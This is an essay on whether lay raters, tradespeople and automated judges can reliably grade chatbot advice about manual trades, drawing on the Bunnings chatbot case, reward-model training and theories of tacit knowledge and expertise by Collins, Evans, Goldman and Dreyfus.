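# Checking AI Advice About Crafts and Trades That Are Learned by Practice

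## Why claims about manual trades are hard to check

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions about welding, wiring, plumbing, building and cooking as fluently as questions about history. People learn this kind of work mainly by doing it, usually alongside someone skilled, and only part of what they learn is written down. The companies that build the models pay people to grade the answers and also use other models as graders. The grades guide training and provide much of the evidence about how reliable a model is. Both uses depend on graders recognising bad advice, which is doubtful for manual trades because the grader may be a lay rater, someone who has never done the work in question. A practitioner, someone who does the work for a living or to that standard, is best placed to object to bad advice.

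### The Bunnings chatbot

In December 2025, a customer in Queensland asked a chatbot run by Bunnings, an Australian hardware chain, how to replace the plug on an extension cord. The chatbot returned six steps, according to Inside Retail's *Bunnings addresses ‘illegal advice’ from its AI chatbot* (2025), but the customer could not legally do the job, which Queensland reserves for licensed electricians. Gen Elliott, the company's chief information officer, said Bunnings was strengthening its safeguards so that the chatbot would refer questions about electrical, plumbing or other licensed work to a qualified tradesperson. *AI hallucinations and the dilemma of false or misleading information* (Miller, 2026) cites the case as an example of how serious a chatbot's mistakes can be.

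A grader can use a rule book to settle whether the customer was allowed to do the work. The Queensland Government's *Don’t do your own electrical work* lists "replacing a plug on the end of an extension lead" among its examples of electrical work, and warns of penalties of up to $40,000 for unlicensed individuals. A grader with no trade experience could find that page quickly. The list was also on Bunnings' own customer forum, where CSParnell had copied it into *DIY electrical and why you should never attempt it*, with a warning based on twenty years' experience as an electrician. But the grader would need a reason to look and would need to know where the customer lived, which the question did not mention.

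The rule seems to differ between states. Mend It Australia (2024), a group that supports volunteer repairers, told the Queensland authorities that it had contacted the regulator in every state and territory. It reported that unlicensed people may repair plug-in household appliances in Victoria, New South Wales, Western Australia and several other places. Yet when Avi7, in *Power Plug*, asked the Bunnings forum about changing the plug on a desk lamp in Western Australia, another member replied that this was not allowed without special training courses. The group is arguing for a cause and the forum member cited no statute, so neither is a reliable substitute for the regulator's own text. Reading that text can still resolve the disagreement.

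Inside Retail did not print the six steps, so its readers cannot judge whether they would have produced a safe lead. An electrician who saw them would check, among other things, that the cord grip clamps the outer sheath and that the earth wire has enough slack to pull out last if someone yanks the cord. A lead with a loose earth wire will run a toaster normally until a fault makes the toaster's metal case live. The Queensland Government says more generally that the danger "often only becomes evident in a fault situation".

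Delayed failure of this kind also limits what people learn from experience. A forum member who replied to CSParnell had spent his weekends from the age of 12 putting new ends on hundreds of his carpenter father's electrical leads, and never heard whether any had failed. The father had run an old arc welder for more than fifty years on a circuit whose fuse wire he had replaced with coat-hanger wire. He could learn from those years that the arrangement worked, but not what would happen in a fault, when the fuse was supposed to melt. So practice alone does not make someone a good judge of every claim about a trade, and on some points experienced tradespeople are wrong and the rule book is right.

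Bunnings has since replaced the tool with an assistant named Buddy, and says much of Buddy's guidance comes from its existing how-to library and its staff's expertise. Referring licensed work elsewhere deals with the legal error, but it doesn't help catch mistakes in advice on jobs that anyone may do, such as tiling, sanding or laying a slab, because there is no regulator's list to check that advice against.

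### How a missed error gets into a model

Developers commonly train a model on grades without anyone trying out its advice, for example by wiring a plug as an answer describes. The model produces two or more answers to the same question, and raters say which they prefer or give each a score. The developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those grades from the text alone. Finally, they adjust the first model so that its answers earn a higher predicted grade, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began.

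Where raters compare answers in pairs, the usual formula gives each answer a reward, r, and sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If raters choose answer A over its rival more than half the time, the formula assigns A the higher reward, whatever their reasons. Suppose A contains a practical error, meaning advice that reads well but would fail or do harm when carried out, and that takes experience of the work to notice. One rater in ten notices the error and always rejects A. The other nine miss it and prefer A 60 percent of the time because it is clearer. A then wins 54 percent of the comparisons and gets a reward about 0.16 higher than its rival's. With these invented numbers, more than a sixth of raters would have to notice the error before training discouraged it.

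A real reward model generalises from many thousands of comparisons, so no single pair determines a score. But raters who consistently miss the same kind of error bias the scores in one direction. At best, the error doesn't lower the answer's score. It may even raise the score, since an answer without an awkward warning is shorter, and "I would have to see it first", often a tradesperson's honest reply, can look evasive next to a confident list of steps.

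Developers can also grade answers with an automated judge, a reference answer or a rubric. An automated judge is a language model prompted to grade a model's output. It costs far less than a person and can grade thousands of answers in an hour, but it too has only the text to go on. A reference answer, which an expert writes in advance, gives the grader something to compare with and works best where a question has one right answer. A rubric is a list of written criteria that the grader applies one by one. If a practitioner has put "tells the user to isolate the supply" on the list, a lay rater can check for it without knowing why it matters. The practitioner's knowledge then goes into writing the list rather than grading, so no criterion will specifically cover an error the practitioner did not foresee.

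A machine can run computer code or check a formal proof, so checking them doesn't have to depend on a grader's judgement. Testing advice about a trade in the same way means doing the job and seeing whether the work holds up, which takes materials, time and sometimes years of waiting.

### Tacit and explicit knowledge

Explicit knowledge is knowledge that has been, or could be, written down, such as a torque value or a clause of a wiring code. Tacit knowledge is what a person can do or judge but cannot fully put into words. Two philosophers contributed most to this distinction.

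In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. He was arguing against the idea that every skilled act involves first consulting a rule and then carrying it out. A person can also consult a rule well or badly. If consulting it well required consulting another rule, there would always be one more rule to consult, and nobody could begin work. Ryle concluded that at some point people must simply be able to do things. Some later philosophers disagree and treat knowing how as a special kind of knowing that. On either view, graders face the same difficulty, because a person who has the relevant knowledge may still be unable to write it out for someone else.

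Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, people can recognise a face among thousands without being able to say how. In an earlier book, Polanyi described how cyclists stay upright by steering into each fall along a curve that depends on the angle of lean and the square of the speed. Most cyclists have never heard of this rule, and learning it does not enable anyone to ride.

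A chatbot's advice on plastering is explicit, because it is text, but the competence needed to judge it may be tacit. A plasterer who reads "wait until the surface is firm" remembers many surfaces and knows how early or late a beginner would act on the advice, while a lay rater has only the sentence to go on. A rater can catch many errors by checking the advice against a better text. That doesn't work when the error is in how the advice fits a particular job, because the rater then has to picture the job.

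Some knowledge that tradespeople once gained only through practice can later be written down. Concrete finishers, for example, have turned part of their judgement into a rough measure, the depth of the print that a boot leaves in the slab, and a beginner can read about that in a manual.

### Four kinds of wrong advice

Wrong advice about a trade can take at least four forms, and a lay rater's chances differ between them. The examples are invented.

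The simplest kind of error is a false specification. For example, a chatbot might tell a car owner to tighten the wheel nuts to 180 newton-metres when the handbook for that car specifies 110. A lay rater can confidently mark this wrong if the question identifies the car and the rater checks the handbook. This takes no experience of the work, so most errors of this kind fall outside the definition of a practical error.

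A claim is harder to check when it applies a rule to the wrong situation. The owner of a house from the 1880s asks how to renew the crumbling mortar between the bricks, and the chatbot recommends a strong cement mortar. That is reasonable for hard modern brick, but in a wall of soft old brick the cement can trap moisture, which makes the faces of the bricks flake off. A rater who looks up cement mortar will find plenty of pages that recommend it for outdoor walls. The correction is in print too, but only a rater who already suspects that the age of the house matters will search for it. The Bunnings answer may be another example, because a customer in one state received instructions that could be acceptable in another.

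When a guide leaves out a step or warning, a rater has no claim to look up. For example, a guide to finishing a table with linseed oil might correctly cover sanding, wiping on the oil and drying time, but omit the warning on the tin that oil-soaked rags heat up as they dry and can catch fire if heaped in a bin. A rater who checks every sentence will still pass the guide, because every sentence is true. Someone who has oiled furniture would probably notice the missing warning at once, and so would a lay rater with a good rubric.

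Last, the advice may contain a wrong judgement of feel, sound or look. A man laying a concrete slab on a hot, windy afternoon writes that the surface already looks dry and asks whether he can start the final trowelling. The chatbot says yes, but the wind has dried only the top, and the concrete underneath is still soft and releasing water. Trowelling now would seal that water in, and the top layer may later come away in sheets. An experienced finisher would distrust the look of the slab and press it with a hand or a boot. A lay rater can read that crusts form in hot wind, but neither the rater nor a practitioner can be sure from the text alone whether this slab has one. The practitioner does know that the slab needs to be tested on site before anyone answers the question.

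### How many tradespeople use chatbots at work

Independent figures come mostly from the United States. Bick, Blandin and colleagues surveyed workers aged 18 to 64 in four waves between August 2025 and May 2026 for *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). By the last wave, 45 percent of all workers used generative AI for their jobs. Across the four waves, the share was 11.2 percent among general maintenance and repair workers and 10.4 percent among painters and paperhangers, both among the ten occupations with the lowest use.

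Broader categories give higher numbers. In the second quarter of 2026, the share was 33.9 percent in construction and extraction, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026), and 37.9 percent in production work, according to Bick and colleagues' matching series for factories and workshops. These groups include supervisors as well as manual workers. The construction figure also fell from 43.4 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 27.3 percent in the next quarter, which seems more likely to reflect a small sample than a widespread change in use. Use is not low in all repair work. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) puts the share at 75.7 percent among computer and office machine repairers.

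Using a chatbot "for your job" may mean writing invoices. SlashGear's *Even Plumbers Utilize ChatGPT To Perform Their Duties* describes a Milwaukee plumbing firm that uses ChatGPT to write invoices and proposals and to suggest fixes for difficult water heaters. When Bick and colleagues asked about particular tasks, no respondent reported using AI to inspect electrical systems for defects. However, their table includes any task with at least 20 observations, so that result may be based on very few people.

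Companies with something to sell tend to report higher AI use among tradespeople. Bourne AI, which promotes AI guidance for the trades, surveyed 1,000 skilled workers in the United States and Europe in mid-2026. Plumbing & Mechanical's *New Survey Reveals the Job Tradespeople Most Want AI to Solve* (2026) reports that about a third had tried a consumer chatbot on the job, and that 42 percent in building services such as plumbing and electrical work were using one. SlashGear cites a survey by Housecall Pro, which sells software to trade firms, in which more than 70 percent of tradespeople had tried AI tools and nearly half were active users. The toolmaker DEWALT also has products to sell, but its survey found that only about 8 percent of US construction professionals regularly used AI in their work, according to Construction Equipment's *AI in Construction*. Much of the variation is probably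 due to the difference between trying a tool and relying on it.

Google has studied the logs of its own products, and it has an obvious interest in the results. Google's *Understanding the AI economy* describes car technicians and industrial mechanics using chatbots for diagnosis and troubleshooting, and Axios' *Google* (2026) mentions electricians looking for wiring diagrams. These uses are closer to hands-on work than writing invoices is. But Bick and colleagues point out that software that sorts chats by task typically has no access to the user's occupation. If that holds for Google's logs, some of the people described as electricians may be homeowners trying to fix a socket.

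The occupational surveys leave out homeowners, a group that presumably includes the Bunnings customer. Bick and colleagues found that 55 percent of American adults under 65 use generative AI outside work, but that figure covers use for any subject, not only tasks like house wiring.

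## What theories of expertise say about who can judge

Sociologists and philosophers have written a lot about who can judge an expert's claims, but they mostly had scientists and expert witnesses in mind, so their theories need some adjusting to fit a trade.

### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Harry Collins, a sociologist who has long studied how scientists pass on skills, divides tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from putting it into words.

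Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, perhaps because they are keeping a secret or because they don't realize anyone needs telling. A floor layer leaves new boards in the room for several days before installing them, so the wood adjusts to the humidity of the house. He may not mention this to a customer who asks how to lay a floor, because everyone he works with does it. If the customer asks why the boards are lying there, he can explain in a sentence.

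Somatic tacit knowledge depends on what human bodies and brains can do. A welder has to hold the tip of a stick electrode a few millimetres from the metal as the rod burns shorter. Welders correct the gap faster than anyone could follow an instruction, yet engineers can describe the movement well enough for a robot to make it. Polanyi's rule for cyclists can also be stated, but a rider on Earth can't apply it in time. On the Moon, where a bicycle would topple more slowly, a rider might be able to. *Bicycling on the Moon* (Collins, 2007) takes its title from this idea.

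Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and changes with it, so people pick it up by living or working among its members. A plasterer needs it to decide how flat a wall must be. A wall that would pass in a garage may bring complaints in a hallway where a window throws light along it, and the owner of an old cottage may want the walls a little uneven. Collins gives the example of a master baker. Machines can do much of the baker's work, but they can't judge how much a loaf may vary and still be acceptable.

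Collins holds that people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but that nobody can foresee how to do so for collective knowledge. His standard is generous, since it counts building a machine as one way of making knowledge explicit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that a robot riding a bicycle by Polanyi's formula changes nothing about what a human cyclist knows. Raters have reason to take this objection seriously, because a complete description of a welder's hand movements could run a robot and still not help a rater decide whether "keep a short arc" is enough guidance for a beginner. Of the three kinds, relational knowledge is the easiest for a rater to use once someone has written it down.

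A practitioner may also do the right thing without knowing that it matters. In the 1970s Collins visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found that no scientist managed it from written sources alone. Some builders kept one electrical lead short because it was short in the design they were copying, without knowing that its length affected whether the laser worked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* casts doubt on whether this counts as knowledge of any sort, since nobody seems to have had it. If a chatbot had recommended a longer lead, a scientist with a working laser might well have agreed. Trades learned by copying presumably contain details like this, and a practitioner could miss an error in them as easily as a lay rater.

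### Levels of expertise, and where graders stand

Collins and his Cardiff colleague Robert Evans classified expertise in *Rethinking Expertise* (2007). Their classification begins with ubiquitous expertise, the large body of tacit knowledge that people need to live in a society, such as how to speak its language. Five levels of specialist knowledge build on that (Caudill, Conley and colleagues, *The Third Wave in Science and Technology Studies*, 2019). The welding examples in the table are invented.

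| Level | What the person has | Example from welding |
|---|---|---|
| Beer-mat knowledge | A fact short enough to print on a beer mat | Knows that welding joins metal by melting it |
| Popular understanding | The gist, from magazines or videos | Can explain why damp electrodes are a problem |
| Primary source knowledge | What the specialist literature contains | Has read the welding codes and the manufacturers' data sheets |
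| Interactional expertise | The ability to talk about the work as welders do, without being able to weld | Has spent years discussing jobs with welders |
| Contributory expertise | The ability to do the work competently | Welds for a living |

People can reach the first three levels by reading, but to reach the other two they have to spend a long time among specialists. Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, explains that the specialist literature is not enough on its own because people in the field ignore some papers that look like every other paper in the journal, and an outsider can't tell which ones. The equivalent in a trade might be an old manual that fitters no longer trust, or a drying time on a tin that painters double in winter.

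Collins and Evans also list five ways of judging experts. Ubiquitous discrimination relies on ordinary social sense, such as noticing whether a speaker seems honest and consistent. Local discrimination relies on knowing the people involved, as when neighbours know which roofer never comes back to fix a leak. Neither requires understanding the subject. Technical connoisseurship is the skill of an art critic who does not paint. The reading notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009) quote a description of it as "experience within the conventions of judgment rather than experience of the skill itself". In downward discrimination, a specialist judges someone who knows less. Referred expertise is expertise from another field. Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016), in *Expertise revisited II*, later divided it in two, because some people learn to speak the new field's language before applying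 what they know, while others only use their experience of one field to judge the experts in another.

A lay rater has ubiquitous expertise and perhaps some popular understanding of the trade, and so has to judge mainly by ubiquitous discrimination. This works much better in conversation with a builder, who may hesitate or contradict himself when he doesn't know the subject well, than on text from a model that writes in the same confident tone whether or not it is right.

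A rater who has read the wiring code and three manuals has primary source knowledge. They will catch false specifications and many rule violations, but will have trouble telling which source applies to the job and which sources electricians ignore.

Site managers are a good example of interactional expertise. They coordinate bricklayers, roofers and electricians mostly by talking to them, and nobody can practise every trade on a site. Collins makes the same point about managers of large scientific projects, who choose between technologies they don't build. Many site managers began in a trade, so they have contributory expertise in that one and interactional expertise in the rest. Years of looking at finished work also give them something like a critic's ability to judge it.

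Practitioners have contributory expertise. According to Collins, they also have interactional expertise, because nobody can learn a specialism without learning to talk about it. They would seem to judge a chatbot by downward discrimination, which is dependable only when the judge knows more than the one being judged. A chatbot may know less than an electrician about how a cable behaves in an old wall but more about last year's amendment to the code. The practitioner must also belong to the right trade. According to a review of *Rethinking Expertise* in American Scientist, the classification works when one specialty clearly covers a problem and less well when several compete. A damp patch on a bedroom wall could be a job for a roofer, a plumber or a bricklayer, and each may favour an explanation from their own trade.

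An automated judge is the hardest to classify. Its training text includes codes and manuals, which suggests primary source knowledge on a scale no person could match. It also includes many forum arguments between tradespeople, which are closer to the talk that gives people interactional expertise. Collins and Evans say people acquire this expertise through immersion in a community's spoken language, and no model has been immersed in the talk of a building site. Collins expected that to show in how machines converse. In *Response to Selinger on Dreyfus* (2008), he predicted that no machine would pass a well-designed Turing Test, in which a judge questions a hidden machine and a hidden person, without some means of embedding it in social life. In 2016 he still called fluent speech by computers a distant dream. Language models now converse fluently about almost anything, so either written text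 supplies a good part of what people get from immersion, or fluency is a weaker sign of expertise than Collins and Evans supposed. Their standard for interactional expertise also includes making sound technical judgements, and an automated judge could talk like a welder without being able to make them.

### Goldman's novice and the two answers

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. The novice has no opinion on the subject, or none that he trusts, and has no time to become an expert. Goldman focused mainly on intellectual experts and set aside people who excel at a skill, such as violinists and billiards players. But he admitted that the boundary between the two kinds of expert is not sharp, and one of his best examples involves repairs.

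A rater who has to choose between two answers about a repair is in much the same position. Suppose the owner of an air conditioner reports that it has stopped cooling and that ice covers the indoor coil. Answer A is to connect a gauge and add refrigerant if the pressure is low. Answer B is to switch off the cooling, let the ice melt and replace the air filter before measuring anything. B is better because a blocked filter can cause the ice and also lower the pressure, so an owner who follows A may overfill a system that already had enough refrigerant and damage the compressor. A rater who doesn't know this can mistake A for the more expert answer because it involves taking a measurement with an instrument.

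Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use, including the arguments that the experts give. He separates exoteric statements, which a novice can check, from esoteric ones, which only specialists can. The claim that a filter can lower the refrigerant pressure is esoteric for most raters. A novice can still compare how the experts argue. If one answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Model answers in a comparison usually don't reply to each other, so the rater can compare only their style. Goldman warns that polish misleads wherever people are paid to have it, as coached witnesses are. Training a model on raters' grades creates a similar incentive for polish.

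Another kind of evidence is the number of other experts who agree. Goldman shows with probabilities why a head count can mislead. Let R mean that the advice is right, X that one expert gives it and Y that a second expert agrees. X multiplies the odds of R by

P(X given R) / P(X given not R),

and the second expert's agreement multiplies them again by

P(Y given X and R) / P(Y given X and not R).

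If Y would follow X equally often whether the advice is right or wrong, the second fraction equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. In a made-up example, a model recommends refrigerant in 60 percent of cases where that is right and 30 percent of cases where it is wrong, so its recommendation doubles the odds that refrigerant is right. If a rater asks the same model again and it repeats itself 90 percent of the time either way, the repeated answer does not change the odds. If a technician who inspects the machine agrees in 80 percent of cases where the model is right and 20 percent where it is wrong, the technician's agreement multiplies the odds by four.

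Coady replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about opinions that are not independent does not always hold. For instance, it may fail when a follower is good at choosing whom to follow, because the choice is then informative. This gives us little reason to treat repeated answers from one model as additional evidence. Different models may offer somewhat more independence, but they have learned from many of the same web pages.

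Goldman's novice can also ask what other experts think of the two rivals, or look at the rivals' credentials. Credentials depend on the judgement of whoever awards them. A technician's licence reflects an examiner's view, but a model's place on a leaderboard may reflect the votes of lay raters. A rater who relies on that kind of leaderboard is relying on other people in the same position. The two answers a rater compares also often come from the same model, so the rater cannot use its reputation to choose between them.

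The same difficulty affects evidence of bias. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of papers with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of papers sponsored by drug companies. A rater could reasonably be suspicious if a shop's chatbot recommended one of the shop's own air conditioners, but there is no such difference in interests between A and B.

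Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice cannot tell in advance which repair will work on a broken car or air conditioner, but anyone can see afterwards whether it runs. Someone who repeatedly picks the right repair must know something, and a novice can establish that without becoming an expert.

A rater who grades text never sees the repair. Even an owner who sees it could draw the wrong conclusion, because the ice may melt overnight while the air conditioner is off, and the next morning it will cool for a while whichever answer the owner followed. Goldman allows for this by saying that the treated system should recover faster than an untreated one, but owners rarely have a second broken air conditioner to compare. A track record also describes a source, not a particular answer, so even if a model gives good repair advice nine times in ten, the rater still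 has to work out whether answer A is good.

Goldman calls his own conclusion mixed, and it is less encouraging for this rater because most of his evidence concerns who is speaking, whereas the rater has to choose between two pieces of text that may have the same source. A source may also be in no position to know, as in Goldman's example of someone who listens with closed eyes to a man describing passing cars, then looks and sees that the man is blindfolded. Similarly, a model that answers a typed question about an icy coil hasn't seen the coil. That is a reason to trust both answers less, but it doesn't help the rater choose between them.

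### The argument that judging requires practice

These theories suggest an argument against using lay raters for advice about trades. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. A grader can catch wrong advice by noticing a fault in the text, by checking the text against a reliable source, or by knowing what would happen if someone carried the advice out.
2. Some wrong advice reads well and gives a grader who lacks that knowledge no reason to look for the source that would correct it.
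3. Knowing what would happen on a particular job depends largely on tacit knowledge.
4. People gain this tacit knowledge only by doing the work.
5. Therefore, a grader who has never done the work cannot reliably catch wrong advice of this kind.

The word "reliably" matters in the conclusion because a nervous rater who marks down every answer about gas or electricity will catch some bad advice by accident but also reject good advice.

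The argument also risks being true only by definition. If noticing a practical error takes "experience", and "experience" can only mean having done the work, then nobody else could notice one, and no experiment would be needed to prove it. The claims worth disputing are that chatbots often make such errors and that people cannot get the relevant experience in other ways, such as by inspecting jobs or talking to the people who do them.

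### Can people judge work that they cannot do?

Many people seem to judge work they could not do themselves. Restaurant critics recognise overcooked fish without being able to run a kitchen, a coach can be slower than every runner on the team, and some building inspectors never worked in the trades they inspect. Collins and Evans include such people under technical connoisseurship. Collins and colleagues concede that they have never settled where judging ends and contributing begins, since a peer reviewer or a literary critic seems to do both.

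These examples count against the claim that only people who do the work can judge it. They offer less support for lay raters, because the critic tastes the fish and the inspector can put a spirit level against the wall. A rater gets something more like the recipe, and predicting how a dish will turn out from its recipe is a different skill from tasting it. Coaches and inspectors have also seen the results of many attempts, and people's intuitions tend to become reliable only with that kind of feedback. An inspector who has opened up a hundred failed shower walls might judge advice on waterproofing better than a tiler who never goes back to see his old jobs. The examples don't support relying on raters who have neither done the work nor seen how it turns out.

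A more radical objection is that language itself carries much of the practical understanding. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) accepts the social embodiment thesis, which holds that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have. He rejects the individual embodiment thesis, which holds that each person needs such a body to learn the language.

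Collins and Evans illustrate the difference with a lion in *Expertise Revisited I* (2015). A society of talking lions would not have our concept of a chair, because lions don't sit as people do. But a lion cub that was capable of speech and grew up among people could learn to talk about chairs and recognise them without ever being able to sit on one. Plasterers' talk would work the same way. Plasterers have words for how a surface drags under the trowel only because they have hands and use trowels, but someone who spent years with them might learn to use those words correctly without having plastered a wall.

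Collins and Evans's main real case is Madeleine, a woman whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks described as almost totally disabled from birth yet completely fluent. They say Sacks's account is not a reliable source for this purpose, since he was writing with other aims. They also propose the strong interactional hypothesis, that in principle someone with only interactional expertise can become so fluent that no test involving language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. They present this as a bold conjecture that may be false. It is hard to test, because a person who fails may not have had enough contact with practitioners, and a person who passes may have picked up some practice. Later Imitation Game experiments applied the hypothesis to real participants, who tried to pass as members of a group they didn't belong to.

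Collins offers himself as another case. After years among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, he found in the late 1990s that he could discuss technical questions with them. In 2000 he argued heatedly with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to build detectors four kilometres long. Relying on the arguments of Bob Spero, a dissatisfied LIGO scientist, Collins said that tests on a 40-metre prototype had not taught the team enough about noise to justify building the large machines. Barish replied that most of the remaining work was engineering. The exchange shows that a sociologist could follow a specialist dispute and press one side of it, but not that he could have spotted the problem by himself, which is what a rater has to do.

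Choosing between two written answers involves only language, so if the hypothesis is true, a site manager could grade advice as well as the tradespeople do. Collins and Evans say that understanding gained through talk can be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements, though it doesn't enable anyone to do the work. But Collins's own immersion lasted decades, and he describes gaining such expertise as long and hard. A lay rater who spends twenty minutes on an answer about roofing has had no such immersion.

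The remaining objection is that much trade knowledge is already published. Manufacturers publish installation guides, and retired tradespeople explain on video what they once showed only to apprentices. The advice about filters and icy coils is easy to find. Relational tacit knowledge becomes explicit as soon as somebody asks about it, and many people ask online. An automated judge may have been trained on far more of these explanations than any one technician has come across.

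This objection is strongest against the idea that a grader will have no reason to look for the correction. A lay rater might have none, but a judge that has already learned the correction doesn't need to look for it. Published writing may still leave out questions that matter because no one has asked them. The laser builders, for example, could not have written down the rule about the short lead because they didn't know it. Even when the right page exists, a model has to work out whether it fits a particular house, although it can learn something about that from people who describe their houses and argue over the answer.

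### Replies from Dreyfus and Selinger

The main opposition to Collins comes from followers of Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher who argued from the 1960s onwards that computers could not be intelligent without bodies. He and his brother Stuart described how people progress from novice to advanced beginner, competent, proficient and finally expert. Beginners follow rules, while experts see what the situation calls for and respond. A skilled typist slows down if she goes back to following the rules from her first lessons. According to *Expertise and Society*, both sides think that expertise consists largely of tacit knowledge, but the Dreyfuses locate it in the expert's body, while Collins and Evans locate it in how experts talk and think.

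If the Dreyfuses are right, someone who has learned only how plasterers talk knows what plasterers say about their responses but doesn't have those responses. This might not show in conversation, but it would show when a new case came up that nobody had talked about.

Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, accuse Collins of stretching the idea so far that activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators all count as equals. The same could happen with trades. A home-improvement journalist, a tile maker's sales representative and a site manager can all talk convincingly about waterproofing a shower, but only the site manager is likely to have had to pay for a leak. Collins and Evans have partly met this criticism by insisting on deep immersion and rejecting what they call a "lite" version of the concept, but it is still hard to tell from someone's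 speech how deep their immersion was.

Evan Selinger also attacks the example of Madeleine. She could not do most of what other people do, but she had a body with a front and a back, and Selinger and Dreyfus think this made language possible for her. In Selinger, Dreyfus and Collins (2007), *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, Selinger challenges Collins to show how an entity with no body at all could become fluent in any language. Collins concedes that he had proved less than he thought about the irrelevance of the body, but says that Selinger's argument requires only a very minimal body. He would rather find out by experiment how much people can still learn as their bodies allow them to do less. Dreyfus answers that Collins still misses how much full understanding depends on bodily engagement.

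Language models have met Selinger's challenge as he worded it, if fluency means holding a conversation. They learned to do this from text written by people with bodies, which fits the social embodiment thesis but is hard to reconcile with the individual one. Dreyfus's reply holds up better because it was about full understanding. A model could write fluently about trowels and still fail to anticipate that a beginner will press too hard.

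Ribeiro found that people more deeply immersed in practical matters tended to understand them better, which seems to favour Dreyfus. Collins and Evans reply that more practice usually brings more talk with other practitioners, so the finding cannot show whether the practice or the talk was responsible. A fair test would compare people who have practised a lot but talked little with other practitioners, such as a self-taught tiler who has always worked alone, with people who have done the reverse, such as a site manager who has never held a trowel.

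If expertise is, as Dreyfus argues, a response to the situation in front of the expert, then a concrete finisher who grades a chatbot's answer at a desk is also cut off from much of what his skill responds to. Dreyfus's theory therefore doesn't imply that he will grade answers as well as he finishes concrete.

### Predictions

Collins and Dreyfus disagree about people who have spent a long time around a trade without practising it, but neither gives reason to expect much from lay raters. Both would predict that lay raters catch false specifications when they have time and a reference book, miss most omissions and mistakes about how the work should feel, and favour the answer that sounds more confident. Searching the internet should help them check numbers and rules more than it helps them judge which rule fits the job.

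The two views make different predictions about people with interactional expertise. If language carries practical understanding, people who have spent years among practitioners should pass as practitioners in conversation and find nearly as many errors in written advice as practitioners do. If Dreyfus is right, they may well pass in conversation, but they should find fewer errors than practitioners when the advice concerns an unfamiliar case. A study that measures only how convincingly people talk therefore cannot show which view is right.

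An automated judge is a harder test of whether text is enough to learn how to judge craft advice. If it is, the judge's verdicts should match practitioners' verdicts about as often as practitioners agree with one another, including on missing warnings and on advice that depends on how a material feels. If something essential is never written down, the verdicts should match well on explicit facts but less often on practical errors. The judge should then also tend to miss the errors the advising model makes, because both learned from similar text.

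Giving lay raters a rubric can show what kind of knowledge they lack. If it is relational, a practitioner's list of criteria should close most of the gap between them and practitioners, because the list includes what everyone in the trade took for granted and left unsaid. A gap should remain even with a good list if the missing knowledge is somatic or collective.

If judging advice about a craft requires practice in it, practitioners' grades should predict the results of following the advice better than lay raters' grades do. If they don't, either doing the work does not teach people to judge advice about it, or a written page gives even an expert too little information to judge the advice.

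## Imitation Game experiments on talk without practice

Collins and Evans have tested one prediction of their theory, that people who talk with practitioners for long enough can pass as practitioners in conversation. They call their method the Imitation Game, after the parlour game on which Turing based his test of machines. In that game, a hidden man pretends to be a woman while someone questions him and a real woman. Most of the experiments concern perception or physics, not trades, but one also compared graders with different amounts of expertise, which is close to the situation of a lay rater.

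### How the game works

The game has three players. The judge belongs to the group whose expertise the researchers are studying. Another member of that group, the non-pretender, answers the judge's questions naturally, while the pretender, from a different group, answers as if he or she belonged to it. The judge then says which is which. Arsal, Suss and colleagues (2021), in *The Modified Imitation Game*, describe a version in which the players sat apart and communicated by text message. Judges wrote their own questions, usually six to eight, and gave reasons for their verdicts.

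Suppose a roofer acting as the judge asks another roofer and a site manager how to find a leak that appears only when the wind blows from the west. If the site manager has spent years discussing leaks with roofers, he may suggest looking at the flashing around the chimney, and the judge will have little basis for telling the two apart. If he hasn't, he may suggest only replacing cracked tiles. Neither has to climb a ladder, and Collins and Evans accept that conversation tests only whether someone understands the work. The judge also compares each reply with how roofers talk, not with what stopped the leak, so repeating a mistaken belief that most roofers share would help a pretender pass.

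Judges do no better than chance when pretenders succeed, but also when the questions are dull or the judges are inattentive. In the late 1980s Collins tried and failed to show that women are better than men at spotting men who pretend to be women. Collins and Evans now partly attribute this failure to an inefficient design, because judges of both sexes beat chance in later versions of the game.

### Colour, pitch and sight

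Collins, Evans and colleagues (2006), in *Experiments with interactional expertise*, compared two groups who lack a perception that other people have. Colour-blind people grow up surrounded by talk about colour. People without perfect pitch, the ability to name a musical note without hearing another for comparison, seldom meet anyone who has it. If talk is what matters, the colour-blind people should be able to pass as having the perception they lack, and the people without perfect pitch should not. As predicted, judges could not distinguish colour-blind people from people who see colour normally, but people without perfect pitch could not pretend to have it, according to the summary in Cardiff University's *Publications*.

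The comparison is more informative than a single success, because both groups of pretenders lacked the relevant perception but only one had heard a lot about it. However, the judges also differed. Judges with perfect pitch know that most people don't have it and may easily think of a revealing question, while judges who see colour normally may never have had to think about what that is like.

The same researchers found a large difference when they tested blind and sighted people. Blind people spend their lives talking with sighted people, who mostly spend little time talking with them. Collins reports success rates of 86 percent for blind people passing as sighted and 13 percent for sighted people passing as blind, though there were few participants.

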